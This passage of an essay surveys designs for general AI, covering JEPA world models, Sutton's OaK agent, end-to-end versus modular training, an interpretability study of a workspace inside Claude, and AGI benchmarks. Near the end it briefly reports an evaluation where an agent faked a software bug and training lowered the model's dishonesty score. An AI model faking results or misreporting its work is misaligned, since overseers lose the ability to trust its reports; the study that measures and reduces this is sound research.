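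Meta AI acknowledged in February 2022 that the training of the critic, the construction of the configurator and the use of short-term memory were still to be defined. That June, LeCun filled in some of this. The memory would store each state with its intrinsic cost, and the critic would learn to predict a later cost from an earlier state. If *s<sub>τ</sub>* is the state at time *τ*, training would reduce

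‖*IC*(*s*<sub>*τ*+*δ*</sub>) − *TC*(*s<sub>τ</sub>*)‖<sup>2</sup>

where *IC* is the intrinsic cost, *TC* is the critic's estimate and *δ* is the delay between them.

The configurator is the largest gap. In the robot experiments, people do much of its job by choosing the goal picture, the number of levels and how far ahead to plan. The intrinsic cost module is also missing, so the robot measures only its distance from a goal picture. It has no way to include the penalty for the wet floor, or the behavioural limits that LeCun expects this module to provide.

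JEPA is also a small part of research on world models. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 systems and found that 100 generated observations, mostly video, with diffusion or autoregressive models, while five were JEPAs. The survey focused on models that could replace simulators, so it probably undercounted JEPAs. Only six systems let other software look up the properties of objects while the model was running, so a planner written for one world model will seldom work with another.

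The survey also covers systems that combine world models with RL. Dreamer, for example, learns a compact world model and then trains its policy on experience simulated in that model. Its third version learned reliably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Sutton's proposal also combines the two, but he wants the agent to invent its own subgoals as well.

### Sutton's OaK

Sutton presented his design in a 2025 talk, *The OaK Architecture*. OaK stands for options and knowledge. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking down a corridor until you reach a door. Knowledge here means a model of what will happen if the agent follows an option.

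Sutton wants designers to build in as little as possible about any particular world. The world is much bigger than the agent, so no designer can foresee which concepts it will need. An OaK agent would develop them in a continual loop:

1. It constructs features, which are signals calculated from its experience. One might be high whenever the gripper is holding something.
2. It picks promising features and sets itself the subtask of making each one high.
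3. It learns an option for each subtask by RL.
4. It learns a model of each option, covering where the option ends and how much reward the agent collects on the way.
5. It plans with these models, moving in imagination from the end of one option to the end of the next.

The agent keeps the features that prove useful and builds new ones from them. All its parts keep learning throughout its life. In Sutton's plan, each adjustable number has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns.

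The subtasks have an important detail, which comes from *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues. If an option lasts *k* steps, the agent tries to maximise

*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r<sub>k</sub>* + *V*(*s<sub>k</sub>*) + *b f*(*s<sub>k</sub>*)

where each *r* is an ordinary reward, *V*(*s<sub>k</sub>*) is the future reward the agent expects from the state where it stops, *f* is the chosen feature and *b* is the size of the bonus for reaching it. (This leaves out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.) The agent therefore cares about what happens on the way to its subgoal.

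In the wet-floor problem, suppose the feature is "standing at position 3" and the rewards are the negatives of the costs. Both routes end at position 3 and earn the same bonus, but the dry route's rewards total −2 and the wet route's total −11, so the agent learns the dry one. HWM's lower planner would not favor either route, because it measures only how close it gets to the subgoal. Sutton and colleagues found that, in small simulated environments, options learned this way were more useful for planning than options that took the shortest path.

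OaK also addresses a weakness that the JEPA researchers acknowledge. HWM's training samples waypoints at random or at fixed intervals, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests a method for discovering subgoals might do better. H-JEPA's levels have fixed time steps, and Zhang and colleagues list variable steps as future work. OaK's options have no fixed length, because each ends when its stopping rule applies.

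Nobody has built a complete OaK agent, partly because ordinary neural networks are bad at learning continually. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image-classification tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. They largely prevented the decline by resetting a few little-used units at a time. Sutton still regards continual deep learning and the creation of good new features as unsolved problems, and the rest of OaK's loop depends on both.

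If OaK worked, it would have layers of a kind, because later features and options would build on earlier ones. But each agent would develop different layers from its own experience, so engineers could agree on the learning loop but not on the layers it produces.

### The companies involved

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The H-JEPA paper lists AMI as an affiliation for all five authors, so the company's results include the paper's work on simulated mazes and its plans for recorded robot videos. The pick-and-place results on real robots came from Meta.

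David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to develop RL agents that learn from their own experience, and raised a similar amount. The best evidence for his approach predates the company. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, did the same, but planned with a model it had learned instead of a supplied simulator of the rules. These results are impressive, but board games have clear rules and a definite winner, and a program can easily play millions of practice games.

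Sutton has worked with Keen Technologies, a company founded by the game programmer John Carmack. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a robot that learns to play Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. The demonstration tested learning under physical delays and errors, but it didn't include OaK's loop of inventing features and subtasks.

### Do LLMs predict only tokens?

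LeCun argues that LLMs are the wrong basis for such systems because they predict tokens rather than states of the world. The clearest evidence against a strong version of this claim comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained it on the moves of Othello games, written as sequences of symbols, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

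The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares. To test whether the model used this information, they altered the internal numbers to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board, which is strong evidence that it was using the representation. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a simple linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

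Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, uses this evidence in a broader argument that LLMs are a special case of world models. A world model needs a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how actions change states. In an LLM, the state is the text so far, the action is to choose a token, and the rule is to add the token to the end:

*T*(*s*, *a*) = *s* · *a*

The definition is consistent, but it proves less than it appears to, because a typewriter follows the same rule. As Dubois acknowledges, the rule is trivial, and everything an LLM has learned is in how it chooses the next token. A robot's planner, by contrast, needs a rule that predicts what will happen to a cup when the gripper closes. The Othello result supports his conclusion better than the formal argument does, because it concerns what the model has learned.

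Dubois also claims that several methods lie between LLMs and JEPA. A model can learn to predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or its own next internal state, all from ordinary internet text. The last step, predicting the effects of actions in the world, is the difficult one. He estimates that about 10<sup>9</sup> suitable training samples exist for it, compared with 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text. This step may be easier than he thinks, since V-JEPA 2 learned most of what it needed from video without recorded actions and used less than 62 hours of robot data to learn the effects of actions.

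Several replies follow from LeCun's arguments. The position in Othello follows exactly from the list of moves, whereas a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what a robot needs to know. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict legal moves. It did not have to try to win or compare the consequences of different moves, and LeCun's Mode-2 depends on such comparisons. Dubois accepts that planning in a continuous loop with the physical world is beyond current LLMs.

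In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as an LLM writes. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance of staying on course for 100 tokens is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot correct them, but models that reason before answering often find and fix their mistakes. Errors also accumulate in learned world models, and HWM's second level exists partly to reduce this.

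The evidence shows that training on tokens can produce a representation of the world. A narrower version of LeCun's objection could still be true, that such training is a poor way to learn the effects of physical actions. Astra's maze programs partly address the point about planning, but writing a program that simulates a small game is far easier than writing one that simulates a kitchen.

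## Why does deep learning not supply a settled stack?

The parts of most deep learning systems are as hard to swap as H-JEPA's levels because they too are trained end to end. In end-to-end training, engineers adjust all the parts of a neural network together for one final objective, rather than building and testing each part separately. This often gives better results, but it removes the fixed interfaces that a stack needs.

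### What joint training does to an interface

Suppose a perception module sends a number *z* to a decision module, which produces an answer with error *L*. To adjust a number *θ* inside the perception module, the training procedure calculates

∂*L*/∂*θ* = ∂*L*/∂*z* × ∂*z*/∂*θ*

This is how much the final error changes with *z*, multiplied by how much *z* changes with *θ*. The effect of *z* on the error depends on the current state of the decision module, so the perception module learns to send whatever helps that particular decision module. The decision module in turn learns to use whatever it receives, and nobody specifies what *z* means.

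A small example shows the benefit and the drawback of this approach. Two independent inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, have a mean of zero and variances of 9 and 1, respectively. The channel between the modules carries one number, a weighted sum of the two inputs. The task is to predict *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

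An engineer who builds the perception module alone, without knowing the task, might train it so that a receiver can reconstruct both inputs as accurately as possible. The module then does best by sending *x*<sub>1</sub>, because it varies more. But *x*<sub>1</sub> contains no information about *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the decision module can do no better than always guess zero. If the engineer trains both modules together on the task, the perception module sends *x*<sub>2</sub> instead.

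| What the channel carries | Error in reconstructing both inputs | Error in predicting *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 9 | 0 |

The separately trained module got the best possible score on its own test, but the test was wrong for the task. Joint training fixes this, but it makes the content of the channel depend on the task. If the engineer retrains the system to predict *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, the channel will carry that sum.

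Even a fixed task doesn't determine what the signal between the modules means. The perception module could send −2*x*<sub>2</sub>, as long as the decision module divides by −2, and the error would still be zero. If an engineer connects that perception module to a decision module from another system that expects plain *x*<sub>2</sub>, the prediction is −2*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is wrong by 3*x*<sub>2</sub>. The average squared error is then 9, nine times the error of always guessing zero, even though each module worked perfectly in its original system. A real network passes thousands of numbers between its layers, so it has far more ways to encode the same information.

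*AGI Is Not Multimodal* (Spiegel, 2025, in The Gradient) makes the same point about systems that combine text, images and actions. Developers often convert all three into lists of numbers in one shared space, which looks like a common interface. Spiegel argues that a list's meaning lies in how a particular decoder processes it, so the same list can have inconsistent meanings when text and images are trained with separate objectives.

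Engineers at Google had met the practical version of this problem years earlier. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls it the CACE principle, "changing anything changes everything". If one input to a model starts to behave differently, retraining may change the weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the training settings or the choice of data.

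Improving one module can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose the perception module always sends *x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5 instead of *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the decision module has learned to subtract 0.5. If an engineer corrects the bias without retraining the decision module, the system's error rises from 0 to 0.25. Sculley and colleagues described chains of models that correct one another's mistakes in this way, until nobody can improve any of them without making the system worse.

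Many changes to a large model leave most of its behaviour unchanged, but engineers can't tell in advance which behaviour will change, so they have to test the whole system again. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that the layers of an intelligent system would need to stop an error in one component from spreading. He sketched such a stack by analogy with ordinary computing, but acknowledged that no blueprint exists for its abstractions. He also listed questions that a designer would have to answer, such as how uncertainty passes between layers and what each layer can guarantee.

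### Modular and end-to-end driving

Self-driving cars allow a comparison of the two approaches because companies have put both on public roads. In a modular system, perception software turns camera and other sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Another module predicts where the objects will go, and a planner chooses a path. Engineers can check the list against labelled recordings, and if the car brakes late, they can find out whether perception missed a cyclist or the planner failed to account for her. But the list contains only what its designers thought to include. If it has no entry for where a pedestrian is looking, the planner cannot use that information.

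NVIDIA took the opposite approach in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), training one network to turn a camera image directly into a steering command, using about 72 hours of human driving. The network learned to detect the edges of the road without labels for them. On a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. The team's formula counted six seconds for each human intervention, so 98% means roughly one intervention every five minutes. That was impressive for such a small system, but far from good enough for a driverless car.

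Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, gave a theoretical reason to expect that gap to be hard to close. In a 2016 paper, they constructed cases in which a system that must be extremely accurate needs exponentially more examples when trained end to end than when trained as separate modules with meaningful outputs. They did not show that driving is one of these cases.

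Later designs combined the approaches. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD, which has recognisable modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but trains them together so that the earlier modules serve the planner. On recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, its planned path was on average 1.03 metres from the path the human driver took, and its simulated collision rate was 0.31%. The figures for ST-P3, an earlier end-to-end system, were 2.11 metres and 0.71%.

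This is weak evidence for joint training because the test was a poor one. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple network that received no camera images, only the car's own recent motion and a basic command such as "turn left". It matched the human path at least as well as the leading systems did. Most cars in the recordings carry on as before, so a planner can score well without images of the road.

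Tests that let the planner's choices affect what happens next are more informative. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that a planner based mostly on hand-written rules beat learned planners in simulations of this kind, and a version of it won that year's nuPlan competition. However, all the planners received an accurate list of objects, so the competition tested planning but not perception, where end-to-end training has the most to offer.

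Industry has moved towards joint training. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with one network trained on video. A human driver still had to supervise it. Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers, described a mixed design in December 2025. The system's components exchange learned lists of numbers, and training passes error signals through all of them, but it also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts that engineers can use to check what it does.

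The two companies' safety records can't settle which architecture is better, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps, data and where they operate. Waymo's compromise does show that a safety engineer wants to keep the modular design's list of objects. But if the planner can also use the learned numbers, a correct list doesn't guarantee that the planner relied on it.

### Functions that moved into the model

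The designer of a stack has to decide where each function belongs. For language models, the answer has changed several times in a few years.

In 2022 step-by-step reasoning was a prompting method. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight maths problems with worked solutions before the real question. Google's PaLM model then solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the prompt.

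In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published details of a similar method in January 2025. It rewarded its model, R1-Zero, only for reaching the correct final answer and following the required format, and gave it no worked solutions to copy. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. A program that calls a model like this no longer needs to tell it how to work through a problem.

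Tool use also moved from prompting into training. ReAct, one of the agents described using CoALA, relied on examples in the prompt to show the model how to request a search. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model called Toolformer to insert tool requests into its own text. They let the model try many requests to tools such as a calculator, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on text that included them. OpenAI went further with o3 in April 2025, using RL to train the model to decide when a tool would help.

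Even the management of a long history has partly moved from the harness into the model. Compaction began as a feature of the software, but in November 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Because the model was trained to continue from compacted histories, it might work less well with another company's summary format.

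Only part of each function moved into the weights, mostly the judgment about when and how to do something. A calculator still does the arithmetic, and a harness still stores the history and runs the tools. Work can also move out of the weights and into code, as it did when GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to plan its route through a maze.

This is a problem for anyone who follows Parnas's advice to draw boundaries around the decisions most likely to change. In his example, each decision stayed in its module when it changed, but here the decision moves to a different module. A standard written in 2022 might have included a reasoning layer that supplied worked examples and checked each step, and much of that layer would have been redundant by 2025.

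### A shared workspace inside Claude

Joint training gives a network structure that nobody designed and that researchers have to find afterwards. Othello-GPT's internal board is a small example. A much larger one comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude has something like the central workspace that the Unified Mind Model took from psychology, although nobody built one into it.

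Claude is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current LLMs. For each token, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The researchers wanted to know which words the list would make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h<sub>ℓ</sub>*

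where *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the list at that layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 pieces of text. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to say a word from the use that one particular sentence makes of it. Multiplying by the matrix that the model itself uses to choose tokens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

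This "Jacobian lens" also gives each word its own direction in the residual stream. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of combinations of a few such directions, usually 25 at most. They can read it by listing the highest-scoring words and write to it by swapping one word's direction for another's.

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

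Exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier than exchanging the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the first exchange worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", both should take effect at the same depth. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers.

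The J-space is a small part of the model's activity, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream. To see whether this small part mattered more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues found a representation of each intermediate concept by a different method, without the lens. They then split it in two and exchanged each part separately, using 90 questions:

| What they exchanged | Answer changed as expected |
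|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space, with about 10–15% of the variance | 61% |
| The part outside it, with all the rest | 28% |
| The part outside it, while holding the concept's place in the J-space fixed | 6% |

This is the clearest evidence that the J-space has a special role. It also illustrates the difficulty with Simon's near-decomposability in non-linear systems, because an engineer who judged the two parts by size would have picked the wrong one.

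Other experiments tested whether many processes can use the same contents. A single intervention that exchanged "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent. The model's weights are also consistent with this shared use. In the middle layers, the next stage of processing amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, passed the contents along. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which the model could report an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

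Much of what Claude does bypasses its J-space. When Claude reads a passage in Spanish, its J-space contains "Spanish". Replacing this with "French" makes Claude name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But Claude still continues the passage in fluent Spanish after the same swap, so that task doesn't depend on the label, even though the label is present during both.

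The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest suppression, performance on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely declined. Anthropic's summary, that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", is too sweeping. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. Written reasoning can apparently replace some of what the workspace does, which helps explain why prompting for it worked so well in 2022.

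### How far the evidence goes

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he reports that his group reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so the workspace is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. He was less sure about the finer details, such as the workspace's structural properties, and thought some might not carry over to other models. For some prompts in Qwen, swapping the intermediate word worked about as well as swapping the answer, which makes the objection about smuggled answers harder to dismiss there.

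Nanda also suggests why a shared format would appear. If many circuits produce the idea of basketball and many others use it, they all work better when they use the same direction for it, much as programmers work better with a clear interface. If only one circuit ever reads what another produces, training does not favor the shared direction. In the channel example, the perception module could send −2*x*<sub>2</sub> because only one decision module read its output. If a hundred modules had read it, changing the code would have broken all of them at once.

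The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, call the work a landmark but list several differences from the brain. One is that their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. They regard this difference as unimportant for the question of machine consciousness, but it is a serious obstacle for engineers who want to remove and replace a component, because the workspace has no physical boundary.

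The lens is also crude. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It lists active concepts without showing how they relate, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. Some readouts make no sense. About 25 directions are active at a typical point, but many are near-synonyms. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers. The researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace, and they can't predict whether a new task will need the workspace.

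### Could learned structure become a stack?

The workspace does better than one might expect on some of the four tests for a stack. It has a loose order, in that the readouts are mostly noise for the first third of the model's depth, carry abstract content from about 38% to 92%, and then switch to the predicted next word. It also resembles a narrow interface, because many processes read a few concepts in a common form.

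But most of the model's processing bypasses this interface. An engineer who inspected only the J-space would miss the processing that produces fluent Spanish, and would find a label for the language that had no effect on the next sentence. The interface is also unreliable. When the researchers applied sixteen operations to exchanged concepts, the model gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. These failures may be due partly to the lens, which only approximates the directions the model uses, but an engineer still could not build on an interface that works about half the time.

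Retraining is a further problem because it changes what the workspace contains. The workspace exists before a model learns to act as an assistant, which suggests that the general arrangement is stable. But after the later training, the assistant's reactions to a message appear in the J-space while the model is still reading it. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the contents deliberately, by adding a request to pause and reflect to partly finished tasks and training Haiku 4.5 only on the reflections. On a test where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. When they removed the ethical concepts that training had put in the J-space, the score rose back to 0.22.

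Training on one kind of text improved behaviour in another, which is a beneficial example of the CACE principle. By the same principle, an update made for a quite different purpose might alter the workspace unintentionally. A useful experiment would be to fit the lens to one version of a model, apply it unchanged to the next, and measure how many readouts and exchanges still work. Without evidence that they carry over between versions, the workspace is a discovery about particular models and cannot serve as a specification for future ones.

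Engineers can instead impose an interface during training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a network that identifies birds in two stages. It first estimates named features, such as wing colour, and then chooses the species from those estimates alone. The network got about 24% of birds wrong when the stages were trained separately and about 20% when they were trained together, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network with no named features. On knee X-rays, however, the networks with named features did at least as well as the ordinary one.

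Joint training can undermine even a labelled interface. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that the exact values of the features in such networks can carry extra information. For example, a wing-colour score of 0.83 might also encode something about the beak. The label then describes only part of what the number means, and a person who corrects the score to 1 may remove information that the second stage was using.

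Freezing one side of the interface stops its output from drifting to suit the other side. V-JEPA 2 does this with its video encoder, but gives up whatever the encoder might have learned from the robot's task, the loss measured in the channel example. Engineers can choose how much of that loss to accept, and so far the developers of the best-performing systems have mostly accepted little.

### The "Bitter Lesson" and its critics

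Sutton, whose OaK design lets an agent invent its own layers, gave the best-known general argument against designed structure. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation work best in the long run. Chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton found similar patterns in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity.

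If he is right, a functional stack is the wrong thing to build. Separate layers for perception, memory and planning would encode a human theory of how minds work, and a large enough network would eventually do better without them.

Spiegel replies that people have read too much into the essay, and that ChatGPT would not exist if researchers had refused to think about structure. Many of the advances that made scaling possible came from assumptions about structure. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, and the attention mechanism in transformers is built on the assumption that distant words in a text may bear on one another.

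Mixtures of experts strengthen the reply because they contain literal modules. Each layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral, a model the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two at a time, so it needs only about 13 billion of its 47 billion adjustable numbers per token. Harnesses are also designed structure, and the choice of harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points.

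These examples show that designers still matter, but they also favour Sutton, because convolution, attention and routing determine where information can go without specifying what it is about. When Mistral's researchers checked which experts handled which texts, they found no obvious division by subject. Biology and philosophy papers went to much the same experts, and the clearer patterns involved syntax. The engineers had designed these components, but training gave them roles other than the specialisms that the name "expert" suggests. Harnesses are a partial exception, since a designer may label one store "facts" and another "experiences", but the results for agent memory gave little reason to prefer one set of labels over another.

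Spiegel's own proposal is less favourable to a functional stack than his defence of structure might suggest. He thinks today's systems divide text, images and action in unnatural ways. He would like one perception system to handle everything an agent sees, including writing, and one action system for everything it does. He expects that the present approach of joining separate modalities won't reach human-level AGI in the near term. He bases this on how such systems work and doesn't test it with an experiment.

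Sutton granted that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but objected that progress later stalls. A company with a product to release this year may reasonably accept that. A standard, however, is useful only if many organisations build to it for a long time. OSI's designers could expect that computers would still need to exchange data decades later. Designers of an AGI standard would have to name functions that will still be separate after several more generations of training, and the recent history of reasoning, tool use and context management gives them little basis for choosing.

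## Why has the evidence not settled which architecture is right?

Systems with different internal designs can behave in exactly the same way, and their behaviour is then not enough to identify the design. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Psychologists ran into it when they tested theories of the human mind, and AI researchers face the same problem if they try to choose between architectures by building the rivals and giving them all the same tasks.

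### Two models of a tilted letter

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson, who later designed ACT-R, showed how the problem arises. Psychologists at the time disagreed about how people store what they imagine. Some thought the mind uses something like a picture, while others thought it uses abstract statements, called propositions, for both pictures and words.

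Anderson's example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was tilted, the longer they took, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In the picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter.

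Anderson's other model stores the letter as a list of propositions about its lines, their lengths and their angles, instead of as a picture. It turns the letter by changing the angles that give its orientation. If a letter is tilted by 60 degrees and each step turns it by 10 degrees, both models take six steps and give the same answer after the same delay.

The general argument is short. In the picture model, *E* turns what the person sees into a picture, *T* turns the picture by one step, and *D* decides on the answer. Let *f* translate any picture into propositions and *f*<sup>−1</sup> translate it back. The propositional model then uses

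*E*\* = *f E*,  *T*\* = *f T f*<sup>−1</sup>,  *D*\* = *D f*<sup>−1</sup>

After *n* steps, each *f*<sup>−1</sup> cancels the *f* next to it, which leaves the picture model's answer:

*D*\* (*T*\*)<sup>*n*</sup> *E*\* = *D T<sup>n</sup> E*

The propositional model can produce the same effect by changing an angle in the list, without having to translate anything back into a picture. This is why Anderson thought the rival was no less plausible than the original.

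The argument works only if the translation loses no information. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions, and listed the assumption of a reversible translation as one of five fallacies. In AI, Soar and an LLM agent don't store the same information, so there may be no lossless translation between them, and a well-chosen test could tell them apart.

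Anderson also pointed out that many models make different predictions, and that an experiment which refutes one model refutes all its equivalents. His conclusion was therefore narrower than it is sometimes taken to be. Behavioural tests can rule out some designs, but they may leave several that further tests of the same kind cannot separate.

Anderson also considered other kinds of evidence, including physiology, simplicity and efficiency. He thought that seeing pictures or propositions in a working brain would settle the matter, but that this was unlikely to happen. AI researchers are better placed, because they can read every number inside a network if its developer gives them access. But the structure they find may not match either side's diagram. The workspace inside Claude suggests that an end-to-end network and a system built from modules could be organised in partly the same way.

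### Measures that leave out the design

The main measures of AGI test what a system can do and, by design, leave out its internal structure. Google DeepMind presented one of the first, Levels of AGI, in 2023. It rates a system by its performance and the range of tasks it covers. For instance, a general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Levels of AGI rated the chatbots of the time one level lower, at "Emerging".

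*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both were particularly weak at storing long-term memories. The ten abilities count equally, so a system could score 90% even if it could not remember anything from one day to the next.

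*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a separate score for each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of those adults that the system beats in each faculty.

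So far this is a plan for measuring systems. Burnell and colleagues presented three hypothetical profiles and found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

The faculties are not components, though many share names with boxes in a cognitive architecture. Burnell and colleagues do not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those mechanisms belong to the human brain and an AI system may work differently.

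Suppose three systems learn that a customer has moved, and all three give the right address a week later. One saved the address in a database, another adjusted its weights, and the third kept the whole conversation in its prompt. A test of memory would give all three the same mark, even though an engineer could delete the address much more easily from the first system than from the second.

This lets a regulator or customer who has only the finished product use the measures to compare an LLM agent with a system built on a world model, without knowing how either works. The test also stays valid when a function moves from the harness into the model. For the same reason, the result cannot determine which architecture to build. A low score for memory is a reason to improve memory, but it does not show whether to use a database, the weights or a longer prompt.

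It is often unclear which part of a system produced the score. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They accept that a model will then seem more intelligent in a better harness, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event tests its ability to search and may not test its memory at all.

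### What ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 did and didn't decide

The earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks come closer to testing architecture, because critics of LLMs had made a prediction about these benchmarks. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 and argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet expected that larger models would not be enough and that AGI would need different architectures, which could learn efficiently and combine what they had learned in new ways.

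For five years the results supported him. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. That year a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering. In December OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained to reason, scored about 87.5%, but it used so much computation that the paper puts the cost at $4,500 per task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per task.

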